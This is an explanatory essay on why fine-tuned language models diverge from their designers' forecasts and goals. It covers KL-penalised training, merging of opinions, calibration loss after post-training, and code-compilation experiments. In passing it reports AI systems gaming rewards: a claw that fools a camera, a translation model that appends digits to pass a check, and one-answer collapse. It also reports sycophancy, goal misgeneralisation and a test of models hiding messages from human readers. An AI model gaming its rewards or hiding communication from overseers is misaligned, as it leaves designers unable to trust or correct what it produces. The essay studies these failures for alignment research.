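# How fine-tuning under imperfect control makes a model diverge from its designer

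## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to diverge from its designer?

Fine-tuning is further training for an AI model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of data. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, writes working code or declines dangerous requests. The model does not always behave as its designer predicted or wanted. This happens for several reasons, one of which is that the designer rewards something the model can influence but not fully control.

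*When can a mimic surprise you?* (David Johnston, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of a designer who wants persuasive books. Her model starts out writing books much like the ones in its training data, and she rewards it whenever a randomly chosen person reads one and agrees with its thesis. At first, about one reader in a hundred agrees, and the books that succeed argue for many different theses. After fine-tuning, almost every reader agrees, and every book argues that the sky is blue. The designer got what she rewarded, but whether she got what she wanted and whether she could have predicted the result are separate questions.

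### Models, training and reward

A generative language model defines a probability distribution over texts. After the words "the sky is", a model might give "blue" a probability of 60%, "falling" 5%, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. It draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the words drawn gives the probability of a sentence or, in principle, a book.

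Pretraining initially sets these probabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained to predict the next word. When it gives the actual next word a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to raise that probability. The result is a base model, though the term can also refer to any model a designer starts from, even one that has already had some fine-tuning.

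Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities again. In supervised fine-tuning, the designer supplies examples of what she wants, and the model learns to imitate this narrower set. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, which are scored by a person, a program that runs the model's code, or a second model that predicts what people would prefer. The algorithm then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward, and the goal of training is the distribution over outputs with the highest average reward.

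Under that aim, if one text scores higher than all others, the best distribution puts all its probability on that text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It can happen even when the reward is accurate. Someone may love one poem above all others and still have no use for a model that can write only that poem.

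The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from the base model. The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new distribution $q$ and a base distribution $p$ is

$$D_{KL}(q, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose that 10% of the books the base model generates argue that the sky is blue and the other 90% argue something else. A fine-tuned model that splits evenly between the two has a divergence of $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) \approx 0.51$. A model that generates only books arguing for blue skies has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$, and an unchanged model has zero. The divergence depends on direction, so starting from the even split and moving to 10% and 90% gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. It is infinite if the new model can produce something to which the base model gave no probability, so a model fine-tuned under this penalty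 can only reweight what the base model might already have written.

A KL penalty multiplies the divergence by a constant, $\beta$, and subtracts the product from the average reward. Suppose a blue-sky book earns a reward of 1 and any other book earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that writes only blue-sky books scores $1 - 0.23 = 0.77$, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged model. With $\beta = 1$, it scores $-1.30$, and the highest-scoring model writes blue-sky books about 23% of the time. The designer chooses $\beta$, which determines how much reward it takes to move the model away from its original behavior.

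### Divergence from forecasts and from goals

The KL divergence compares one model with another. The gap between a model and its designer is harder to quantify, partly because the model can depart from what she believes it will produce, from the goals she wants it to serve, or both.

The blue-sky books depart from the designer's beliefs, because she knew that persuasive books covered many topics and had good reason to expect the same variety from a model tuned to persuade. Whether they also depart from her goals depends on what she wanted the books for. Truisms would work if she needed statements that almost anyone would accept, such as a baseline for a survey, but they would be useless if she hoped to change minds on a disputed question.

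A designer can be surprised and perfectly content. Suppose that she tunes a model to write books she enjoys, and that most of the books she has enjoyed were fantasy. The model gives her excellent detective novels. Her forecast of the genre was wrong, and she has lost nothing by it. (Johnston has a less pleasant surprise in his version, where the books she enjoys turn out to be flattery of her.)

The designer can also forecast a model's behaviour correctly and still not get what she wants. Suppose, as in another of Johnston's examples, she knows from long experience that 70% of books with an average rating of 4.8 stars are good. She tunes a model to write 4.8-star books, and three in ten turn out bad, as she forecast. She wanted good books, so those three are failures. Johnston would still count this as a limited success, because the 4.8-star books are good as often as she expected and she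 could decide beforehand whether that was often enough. He calls such a model "synchronised", meaning that its outputs occur with about the probabilities that the designer forecasts from the training data.

Forecasts matter for safety because people act on them. Johnston's May 2023 follow-up, *Opinion merging for AI control*, describes what he calls the misjudgement problem. A man plans to build a powerful AI system and ask it to make him rich. He pictures how life usually goes for people who become rich, likes it, and goes ahead. A better forecaster would have taken into account that a machine will be doing the work, and would have foreseen futures in which the man is rich but worse off, or in which the machine has learned to make money but not for him. The man's mistake is deciding to build the system, and he makes it before the system has done anything.

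The same post gives a smaller example that involves only text. A reader can tell true statements from false ones with 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, at least on the kind of text he normally reads. He tunes a generator to produce text that seems true to him. He may get what he wanted, which is varied text that is 99% true. He may instead get text that is true but trivial, like the blue-sky books, text that is often false but convinces him, or text that does not even seem true.

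If half the statements this reader sees are true, then 99% of those he accepts are true. If only one in a hundred is true and his error rates stay the same, then half of those he accepts are false. Training could make this worse by steering the model toward the particular falsehoods he misses. A designer who relies on a test therefore needs to know whether the model's outputs resemble the material on which the test proved reliable.

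### Two kinds of imperfect control

Imperfect control, in Johnston's sense, means that the model's output does not fully determine the rewarded outcome, because the outcome depends partly on the world. Whether a computer program compiles depends on its text, but a person's enjoyment of a book also depends on the person. Johnston gives the example of a stressful job that dampens a reader's enthusiasm on some days, whatever the book. The same book may earn the reward with one reader but not the next, and strong enough training favours whatever succeeds most reliably. Truisms do well under such a reward because agreement with them hardly varies from reader to reader.

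How the reward reaches the model matters. In the common method that Korbak and colleagues describe, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then tune the language model to raise the reward model's score. Because that score is a fixed function of the text, the language model controls it completely, at least in principle. But the language model does not control any actual reader, so the problem becomes how well the score reflects people's preferences.

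In a wider sense, control is imperfect when the designer can't fully determine what training teaches. A reward marks some outputs as good but doesn't specify which rule the model should learn from them. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI agent that learned to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. The agent was able to collect the coin, and collecting it was the right thing to reward, but the agent had learned a different rule that fitted the training just as well.

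A badly chosen reward is a different fault from either. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to correspond to the designer's actual preferences. In one of their examples, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball. Human supervisors watched through a camera and rewarded what looked like success, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. These faults can occur together or separately. A publisher who wants good books but pays by the word has chosen a poor reward, even though the author fully controls the word count. If a designer wants only readers' agreement, then agreement is the right reward, but it still depends on the readers.

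Most discussion of bad rewards starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) expresses this as $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) represents optimisation as keeping only the cases in which $M$ exceeds a rising threshold. This suits a designer sorting through old books, since she can look up which of them persuaded their readers. In training, however, the text must be chosen before anyone reads it. If the outcome also depends on the reader, choosing texts can lead to quite different books from selecting on outcomes.

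Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break. Selection can pick up noise along with quality, or push into extreme conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. An intervention can cut the causal connection, and other agents can exploit the measure for their own ends. In a reply to a comment on his post, Johnston observed that their list does not single out weak control as a condition that makes such problems especially severe. He is right about that. The blue-sky books fit the category of extreme conditions well enough once they exist, but Johnston adds a claim about when to expect them.

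### The standing of Johnston's argument

Johnston published the post in autumn 2022 as part of a planned entry to an essay contest, the Future Fund AI Worldview Competition. He wanted to explain why "mimics", his name for systems that learn to predict data and then generate more of it, seem safer than systems that learn from reward alone. He proposed that anyone who can forecast a mimic's training data can forecast the mimic, and that some kinds of fine-tuning preserve this advantage while others destroy it. Other writers had credited the apparent safety of mimics to their being less driven by goals. Johnston wrote that language models are already mimics to a fair approximation, so he was not proposing a new design.

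The post reports no experiment of its own. Its author was sure of some of the simpler claims but did not think they were the critical ones. The claim he considered important is that fine-tuning can approximately match the designer's own conditional probabilities in the respects that matter, and that this helps mimics handle more complex problems than other AI architectures can. He expected this to be "almost never true in every last detail" and gave 45% credence to its being roughly true, adding that the figure could swing wildly at short notice. The 45% does not cover the warning about imperfect control, which rests on mathematics that could hold even if the claim about fine-tuning is false. The warning would matter less in that case, because the designer could never have predicted the model anyway.

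Johnston argued that goal misgeneralisation does not happen when the model fully controls the rewarded feature, and should be expected when it does not. Both halves of this claim depend on assumptions he listed in the comments. The model must learn roughly as a Bayesian would, using the rules of probability to revise its probabilities as data arrive, and it must act by sampling from its own predictions. The designer's initial expectations must overlap enough with the model's, and the two must learn from shared data. The agent that walked past the coin had full control and misgeneralised anyway. It was not a mimic, so it does not refute him, but it does show how much his conclusion depends on the assumptions.

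## Why can a designer predict a model that only imitates its training data?

*When can a mimic surprise you?* considers a designer and a model that learn from the same books. Each starts with some expectation of what books are like and revises it after every book. After enough books, their forecasts of the next one agree. The model writes by sampling from its forecast, so if the designer thinks the next real book has a 30% chance of being fantasy, she can give the next generated book the same chance. She doesn't need to know how the model works internally, because a good imitation looks to her just like the training data.

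### When two forecasters come to agree

Johnston takes the agreement from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, which statisticians call merging of opinions. Let $F$ be the designer's probability distribution over endless sequences of books and $P$ the model's. Suppose that neither rules out what the other thinks possible, meaning that any event with probability zero under one also has probability zero under the other. After both have seen the books $x_1,\dots,x_n$, their largest disagreement about any future event $C$ is

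$$d_n = \sup_C \left| P(C \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - F(C \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right|.$$

By the theorem, $d_n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, except on a set of sequences to which both distributions give probability zero. If every event with positive probability under the designer's distribution also has positive probability under the model's, but not the reverse, $d_n$ still shrinks to zero with probability one under the designer's distribution.

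The proof tracks the probability that $F$ gave to the books so far, divided by the probability that $P$ gave them. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, shows that this ratio settles at a finite, positive value. From then on, new books hardly change the ratio, which can only continue if $F$ and $P$ give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next.

Suppose the only question is what share of books are fantasy. A common way to express an opening belief about a share is a Beta distribution, written Beta($a,b$). After $k$ fantasy books in $n$, it gives the next book a probability of

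$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

of being fantasy. Let the model start from Beta(1,1), which gives 0.50, and the designer from Beta(5,1), which gives 0.83. After 3 fantasy books in 10, their forecasts are 0.33 and 0.50. After 300 in 1,000, they are 0.300 and 0.303. The designer's opening belief was the worse of the two, and the ratio of probabilities settles near 0.04, but by then it has stopped mattering to her forecast of the next book.

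More data would not help if one party were certain that the share was 30% and the other that it was 75%. Each has ruled out the other's view, so neither ever changes its estimate, and their forecasts for the next book stay 0.45 apart. The condition also fails, less obviously, for a library in which the share is fixed at exactly 30%, because both Beta priors give probability zero to any single exact share. The theorem does not cover that case, but QuantEcon uses a different theorem for it, and the two forecasts still converge. *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes a weaker kind of merging that can occur without the original condition.

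### Predicting books she could not write

Johnston's more useful case is a designer who tracks only a few coarse features of books, because one who could forecast them word by word could write by sampling from her own forecast and would have little use for the model. Suppose 30% of the books in the library are fantasy, and the designer enjoys 60% of the fantasy and 20% of the rest. She then enjoys $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the library. If the model imitates the library well, she should enjoy about 32% of what it writes, even if she could not write it herself.

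The theorem does not quite prove this, because the designer and the model now see different data. The designer forecasts the next book's features, $Z_n$, from the features of earlier books, while the model forecasts them from the full text of those books, $X_{<n}$. Johnston's first response is to average the model's forecasts over all the texts that could have had the earlier books' features. This gives the forecast that the model's distribution implies for someone who knows only those features, $P(Z_n \mid Z_{<n})$, and it merges with the designer's. But the model samples from $P(Z_n \mid X_{<n})$, and Johnston could not state in general when the two distributions would be close.

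They do become close if the books are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally probable. In that case, past books help predict the next book's genre only by revealing the long-run share of each genre, and a long enough list of genres reveals those shares as well as the full texts do. Books that come in series aren't exchangeable. A fantasy novel that ends on a cliffhanger makes a sequel more likely, and someone with only a list of genres can't see the cliffhanger. Exchangeability also makes the theorem's condition easier to check, because we only need to compare the two parties' initial beliefs about the shares.

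By the time of *Opinion merging for AI control*, Johnston had concluded that merging in every detail does not happen with real language models, which were better than people at predicting the next word but worse than skilled writers at producing long, coherent texts. Later research on reading supports the claim about next-word prediction. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that as language models have become better at predicting words, they have become worse at explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' vast training data and stronger memory. A designer has read only a small fraction of what the model has been trained on, so the assumption of shared data fails at the level of words.

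Prediction is easier with coarse features. If each text either looks right to the designer or doesn't, and is either true or false, there are only four combinations, and she can easily keep an open mind about how common each one is. The main risk is then that the model may be unable to produce some of the combinations on demand. Johnston's father once asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, some questions about economics and spent a day looking for the references it gave, which did not exist. Someone used to human writing would reasonably have expected most of them to be real.

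### How much data, and which features?

The theorem puts no limit on how large the finite $n$ can be, and *When can a mimic surprise you?* leaves open how quickly designers and models converge in practice. QuantEcon simulated two forecasters with strongly opposed priors, Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1). In one run, their forecasts of the next observation differed by only about 0.01 after 600 observations, but $d_n$, which covers the whole future, was still 0.23. Across 80 other runs, the average $d_n$ was 0.49 after 500 observations and 0.30 after 2,000. Convergence also isn't always steady. In a small constructed example, the first observation increases the expected disagreement.

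In the five slowest of those 80 runs, the event being counted had a probability below 0.4%. This matters for safety because many of the outputs a designer most wants to avoid are rare. If one of the thousand books contains dangerous instructions, the earlier priors, Beta(1,1) and Beta(5,1), give forecasts of 0.2% and 0.6%. The absolute gap is tiny, but a designer with the lower forecast would expect 2,000 dangerous books in a million, while the model would write 6,000. The same thousand books were enough to settle the share of fantasy. Johnston raised the general possibility that a model could become very predictable in how well it does its task while its safety properties remain very unpredictable.

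Combinations of features are hard for a similar reason. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a thousand books contain less than one example of each on average. The designer's general understanding of text presumably helps her with the missing combinations, but Johnston had no theory of how much it helps.

A commenter on the original post raised a more basic difficulty. If the designer records every detail of the books she has read, their observed distribution gives zero probability to any new book. To predict new books from frequencies, she must discard some of that detail, which means choosing a coarse model of the world. Johnston agreed that this was a useful picture of why convergence might fail, but pointed out that the theorem does not rely on long-run frequencies. That is correct, but in practice the prior still involves the same choice, because it determines which past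 books count as similar to the next one. If a designer groups books by genre and a model groups them by prose style, their predictions can differ for a long time even when both learn from the same library.

Johnston proposed an experiment to test this idea. Volunteers would label a set of training texts and a set of texts written by the model. One classifier would be trained on the labelled training texts and another on the labelled generated texts, and both would be scored on generated texts. The first classifier represents a designer who knows the training data but has not seen the model's output. If the theory is right, the gap between the two scores should shrink as models become better imitators. The test would check whether texts and labels are related in the same way in the generated texts as in the training texts, but not whether each label is as common. A model that wrote only fantasy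 could pass, so the experimenters would also need to compare how often each label occurs in the two sets.

### How well people predict models

Most research on people's forecasts is about where a model will give correct answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of these forecasts in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise it. The revisions they did make were regular enough for a small language model to predict fairly well.

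People's expectations did not always match what the models could do. After seeing Meta's Llama 2 correctly work out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues used their model of human judgement to score eight language models on how well their performance matched such expectations. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong. For a user who required 99% confidence, and so counted mistakes far more heavily, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. The highest score for that user was 0.392, from a much smaller model, so all eight scores were close. These models are also several generations old.

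People seem to have trouble predicting a model's performance because they expect its abilities to be correlated, as a person's are. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected a high correlation between an AI's different abilities, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. But *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that success varied widely even between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, so knowing that a model was good at a subject was little help. A model's internal activity may be a better predictor. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), researchers used this activity to predict whether a model would succeed before it had written anything, and found that what was difficult for the model differed systematically from what people judged difficult.

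Forecasts of behaviour show a similar pattern. Participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Someone following Johnston's argument would have made a similar forecast, because the model learned from human writing, and would have been wrong. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted its personality. Their predictions correlated with the measured results on all fifteen traits that could be analysed, but they underestimated how sycophantic the chatbot would be.

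A model can also behave better than people predict. Recall's *When 159,973 Humans*, a report on a forecasting contest that Recall ran itself, says the crowd expected GPT-5 to win 72% of comparisons on a test of willingness to hide messages from human readers, but it won only 24.4%. The crowd was much more accurate in predicting that GPT-5 would get better at following an instruction to avoid em dashes.

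This evidence does not refute Johnston. The participants had not studied the training data, and they were usually asked whether an answer would be correct rather than how often a feature would appear. Most of the models had also been through post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, so a fairer test would start with base models.

### Calibration before and after post-training

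Calibration is the closest thing to synchronisation that researchers routinely measure. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are correct. A calibrated model can still disagree with its designer. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated. So is one who correctly gives 0% or 100% each day, but the two never agree. A badly calibrated model, however, has drifted from the frequencies in the data, so a designer who relied on those frequencies would misjudge it.

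In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested how well calibrated models are about the meaning of their answers. They put each question to a model 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and larger ones were no better calibrated than small ones.

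Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation doesn't require the model to be Bayesian. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's responses fall in one group, the group's answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from that group would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and pretraining should find improvements that are easy to learn. This one is easy only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how its responses will be spread across the groups. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They partly assume that pretraining finds these improvements, though their experiments support this.

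The theory allows any rule that sorts texts into a finite number of classes, so the groups could be genres as well as answers. This partly answers the commenter who asked what information to throw away. A designer should expect to predict features whose frequencies the model can estimate in advance, but she should be more careful with a feature that emerges only as the text unfolds. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, their calibration broke down and they were underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the responses gave it.

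Post-training usually makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to follow requests. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7% to the error. One cause may be that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so a model always has a better expected score if it guesses. Tuning can also make answers depend more on wording. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than its base model to paraphrases of the same question, which makes its answers harder for a designer to predict from the question's meaning.

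It is less clear which kinds of post-training harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that it was still fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but not after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning rewards accurate probabilities in the same way as pretraining. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning too. This is probably because the training calibrates a model to the new examples, whose frequencies can differ from those of the original data.

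Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more direct violation of Johnston's assumptions. They asked GPT-4o to produce one of two answers at random, with a 70% chance of the first, and it gave the first answer all 200 times. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. Other tuned models most often chose different numbers, including 73 and 47. Such a model is easy to predict from its past answers, but not from its training data alone.

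The researchers measured this error at each stage of training for OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match with the requested distribution and 1 means no overlap, the base model's error was 0.24. It rose to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on preferred answers and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because a different base model sampled slightly better after training on trillions more words and code symbols without instruction tuning.

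Johnston's argument holds only if a model acts by sampling from its own predictions, but in these experiments the models could still predict the distribution and could no longer sample from it accurately. When Jang and colleagues asked for the whole distribution in a single answer, the average error was 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for every method that asked for one sample at a time. They found a smaller gap on 100 questions from American opinion polls, where the right distribution was not in the prompt. GPT-4o's average error was 0.22 when it directly estimated how the public had answered, and 0.46 when it answered as each of 100 imagined respondents in turn.

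## When does fine-tuning keep the model predictable?

Designers fine-tune a model to change it, so they can't expect the result to match the original training data, but they can hope for a change they can predict. For example, a designer who tunes a model to write only fantasy would like it to write the kind of fantasy found in the training data, with quests and talking animals about as common as they are there. Johnston argued that fine-tuning can achieve this when the output alone determines the reward. Whether a Python function compiles depends only on its text, and so does the rating that a sentiment-scoring program gives a book. An exact formula describes what ideal training would produce for such rewards, though real training often produces something else.

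### The target of training with a KL penalty

With $p$ for the base model and $q$ for the tuned one, as before, and $r(x)$ for the reward of a text $x$, training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

$$J(q)=\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Because $r(x)$ equals $\beta\ln e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

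The quantity $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the base probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all texts it adds up to some total $Z$, which is usually not one. Dividing by $Z$ turns it into a probability distribution,

$$p_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(q)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(q,p_\beta).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is the tilted distribution $p_\beta$.

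This explains the earlier figure of 23% for the blue-sky books. With $\beta=1$, tilting multiplies their base probability by about 2.72, which gives them a weight of 0.27 against 0.90 for all other books. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and their probability rises to 99.96%.

A yes-or-no reward multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor. If the base model writes one passing book three times as often as another, so does the tilted model, whatever the value of $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of failing texts approaches zero, and the tilted model approaches the filtered model. If a share $A$ of the base model's output passes, the filtered model gives each passing text the probability $p(x)/A$ and every other text zero. Generating texts from the base model and throwing away the failures produces the same distribution without training.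 *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, $\ln(1/A)$, of all models that always pass. Johnston reached the filtered model in one step, with a reward of zero for passing and minus infinity for failing.

The same $\beta$ can have different effects on different base models. Dymetman calculates that for 90% of outputs to pass, $\beta$ must be about 0.23 if the base model's outputs pass 10% of the time and 0.45 if they pass half the time. He suggests that designers choose the pass rate they want and calculate $\beta$ from it.

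Graded rewards have no such convenient limit. Suppose that 1% of books score 1.0 and the other 99% score 0.9. With $\beta=1$ the proportions hardly change, but with $\beta=0.01$ the top 1% become more than 99% of the output. A designer can therefore forecast the result much more easily when asking for books with at least 4.8 stars than when asking for as many stars as possible.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Training then searches for the closest approximation to that posterior that a neural network can represent. On this view, fine-tuning can fail because the designer chooses a target that doesn't capture what she wants, or because training doesn't get close to that target.

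### Forecasting a filtered model

If a designer's beliefs about books already match the base model, she can predict the filtered model by conditioning those beliefs in the same way. *When can a mimic surprise you?* gives the example of a designer who tracks whether a program rates each book's sentiment as positive and how often the book describes one person helping another. She then rewards the model for positive sentiment. To predict how much the filtered model will write about helping, she only needs to recall how common helping was in the positive books she has read.

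Suppose that 40% of books are positive, and that 75% of these contain a scene of someone helping, compared with 30% of the rest. The untuned model writes such a scene in 48% of its books, and the filtered model in 75%. If the penalty leaves a tenth of the output without a positive rating, the share is $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.3=70.5\%$. The reward did not measure helping, so the increase in these scenes is a side effect, but the designer could have calculated it exactly in advance.

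This forecast requires that the designer agreed with the model before the tuning, that she can work out the conditional probability (Johnston noted that she may not be able to), and that training reaches its target.

The first condition is harder to satisfy when fewer books pass the test. Suppose the designer's forecasts and the model's probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point on any question about books. If half of the model's books pass the test, the two can differ by up to two points about the passing books. If a tenth pass, they can differ by up to ten. If only one in a hundred passes, there is no limit, and the designer could expect every passing book to be a comedy while the model writes only tragedies. Full control over the output doesn't prevent this. A designer who selects for something rare relies on her knowledge of a small part of the library, where she has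 probably read little.

### Teaching models to write code that compiles

For evidence about training itself, Johnston turned to the experiments of Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*. They trained a small model with OpenAI's early GPT-2 architecture on 713,000 short Python functions, then tuned it to write functions that compile. They checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, so a function could pass and still be useless.

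Before fine-tuning, 56% of the functions the model wrote compiled, even though the researchers had removed every function that didn't compile from its training data. A designer who expected the model to match its data would already have been badly wrong about how often its functions compiled, which was the feature she was about to reward.

The researchers compared three methods. The first simply rewarded the model for each function that compiled. The compilation rate rose quickly, but the functions became much shorter and simpler, and most had only one line. Two standard measures of diversity improved, apparently because short functions have less room for repetition.

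The second method was meant to keep the model close to the original by making the reward for a compiling function equal to its probability under the base model. Nothing improved at first. Then the compilation rate jumped to 100%, and the model wrote one function, which sets an owner's ID, over and over. The average reward is highest when the model always writes the compiling function that is most probable under the base model, so maximizing it destroys the original distribution.

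The third method trained the model to match the filtered model directly. It drew functions from a copy of the model, ignored those that didn't compile, and weighted each of the others by its base probability divided by the copy's probability of writing it. A function therefore counted for less if the copy began to overproduce it. This method raised the compilation rate while preserving the variety of the functions, which became only slightly shorter. Of the three methods, only this one consistently reduced the model's distance from the filtered model, which is the distance that matters to a designer who forecasts by conditioning. The tuned model also became slightly better at predicting held-out human code, presumably because all of that code compiled.

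Johnston's summary describes this third method as fine-tuning with KL regularisation, although the method subtracts no penalty from a reward. The same four researchers tested such a penalty in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) by having a different small model, GPT-Neo, complete functions from their first lines. Fine-tuning on the reward alone again made the functions shorter. With the penalty, they became longer but were simple in structure and repetitive. Fine-tuning towards the filtered model raised the compilation rate from about 40% to about 65% and kept the functions' original length and complexity.

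In a translation task from the same paper, the researchers wanted the French to use digits for numbers, so that "two" became "2" instead of "deux". At first the model did this in 0.6% of cases. When trained on the reward alone, it learned to add all the digits to the end of the translation, which passed the test but ruined the French. With the KL penalty, it barely changed from the original model. Training it to match the filtered model raised the success rate to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality.

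Korbak and colleagues use results like these to argue that this kind of fine-tuning works because of the KL term, not the pursuit of reward. They point out that pursuing reward alone ruins the model, while reducing a divergence without any reward works well. The experiments fit the first half of that argument, but the repetitive functions from GPT-Neo are hard to reconcile with the rest, since training with the penalty should in theory have aimed at a tilted version of the original model, with all its variety. However, these models were very small, and a different penalty schedule might have done better.

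### Why training settles on a few answers

GPT-2 had complete control over its text, but none of the methods that preserved variety got it to write code that compiled every time. Johnston guessed that a model that can't learn the test is in much the same position as one that doesn't fully control the outcome, and wondered whether the slightly shorter functions were a sign of this. Dymetman, a co-author of both code papers, has since given a more detailed account of what goes wrong.

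Developers now commonly train models for mathematics and programming with a yes-or-no reward, in which a program checks each answer. If the only aim is to pass, every model that always passes gets the same perfect score of 1. This includes both the filtered model, which keeps the original model's variety of correct answers, and a model that repeats one correct answer forever. The reward alone gives no basis for choosing between them. Adding a KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model, however small $\beta$ is, provided that the model can represent any distribution.

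Real language models write one token at a time, and for some simple tests, no such model can reproduce the filtered distribution exactly. Training can then only produce an imperfect model, and a small $\beta$ changes which one it selects.

Dymetman illustrates this with a base model that has five possible outputs, the first three of which are valid. The table compares it with four other models. The last two columns give each model's pass rate minus its KL penalty.

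| Model | Probabilities of the five outputs | Valid | Score, $\beta=0.1$ | Score, $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Filtered | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Near copy of filtered | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Lopsided | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| One answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.77 | 0.98 |

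The filtered model is best in both columns. If training can't reach it, the near copy is the best of the other three at $\beta=0.1$ but the worst at $\beta=0.01$, where the model that repeats a single answer is best. The lopsided model is better than the near copy once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064. A designer who expected the filtered model would find the near copy familiar. Lowering $\beta$ seems to bring the target closer to the filtered model, but lowering it far enough would give her the lopsided model or the one that repeats a single answer.

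A second toy model shows this happening in training. It writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if the first and last symbols match. But the model's choice of the last symbol can depend only on the middle one, so the easiest way to produce a valid sequence is to repeat one symbol. At $\beta=0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six valid sequences with a different middle symbol, which the tuned model almost never produced.

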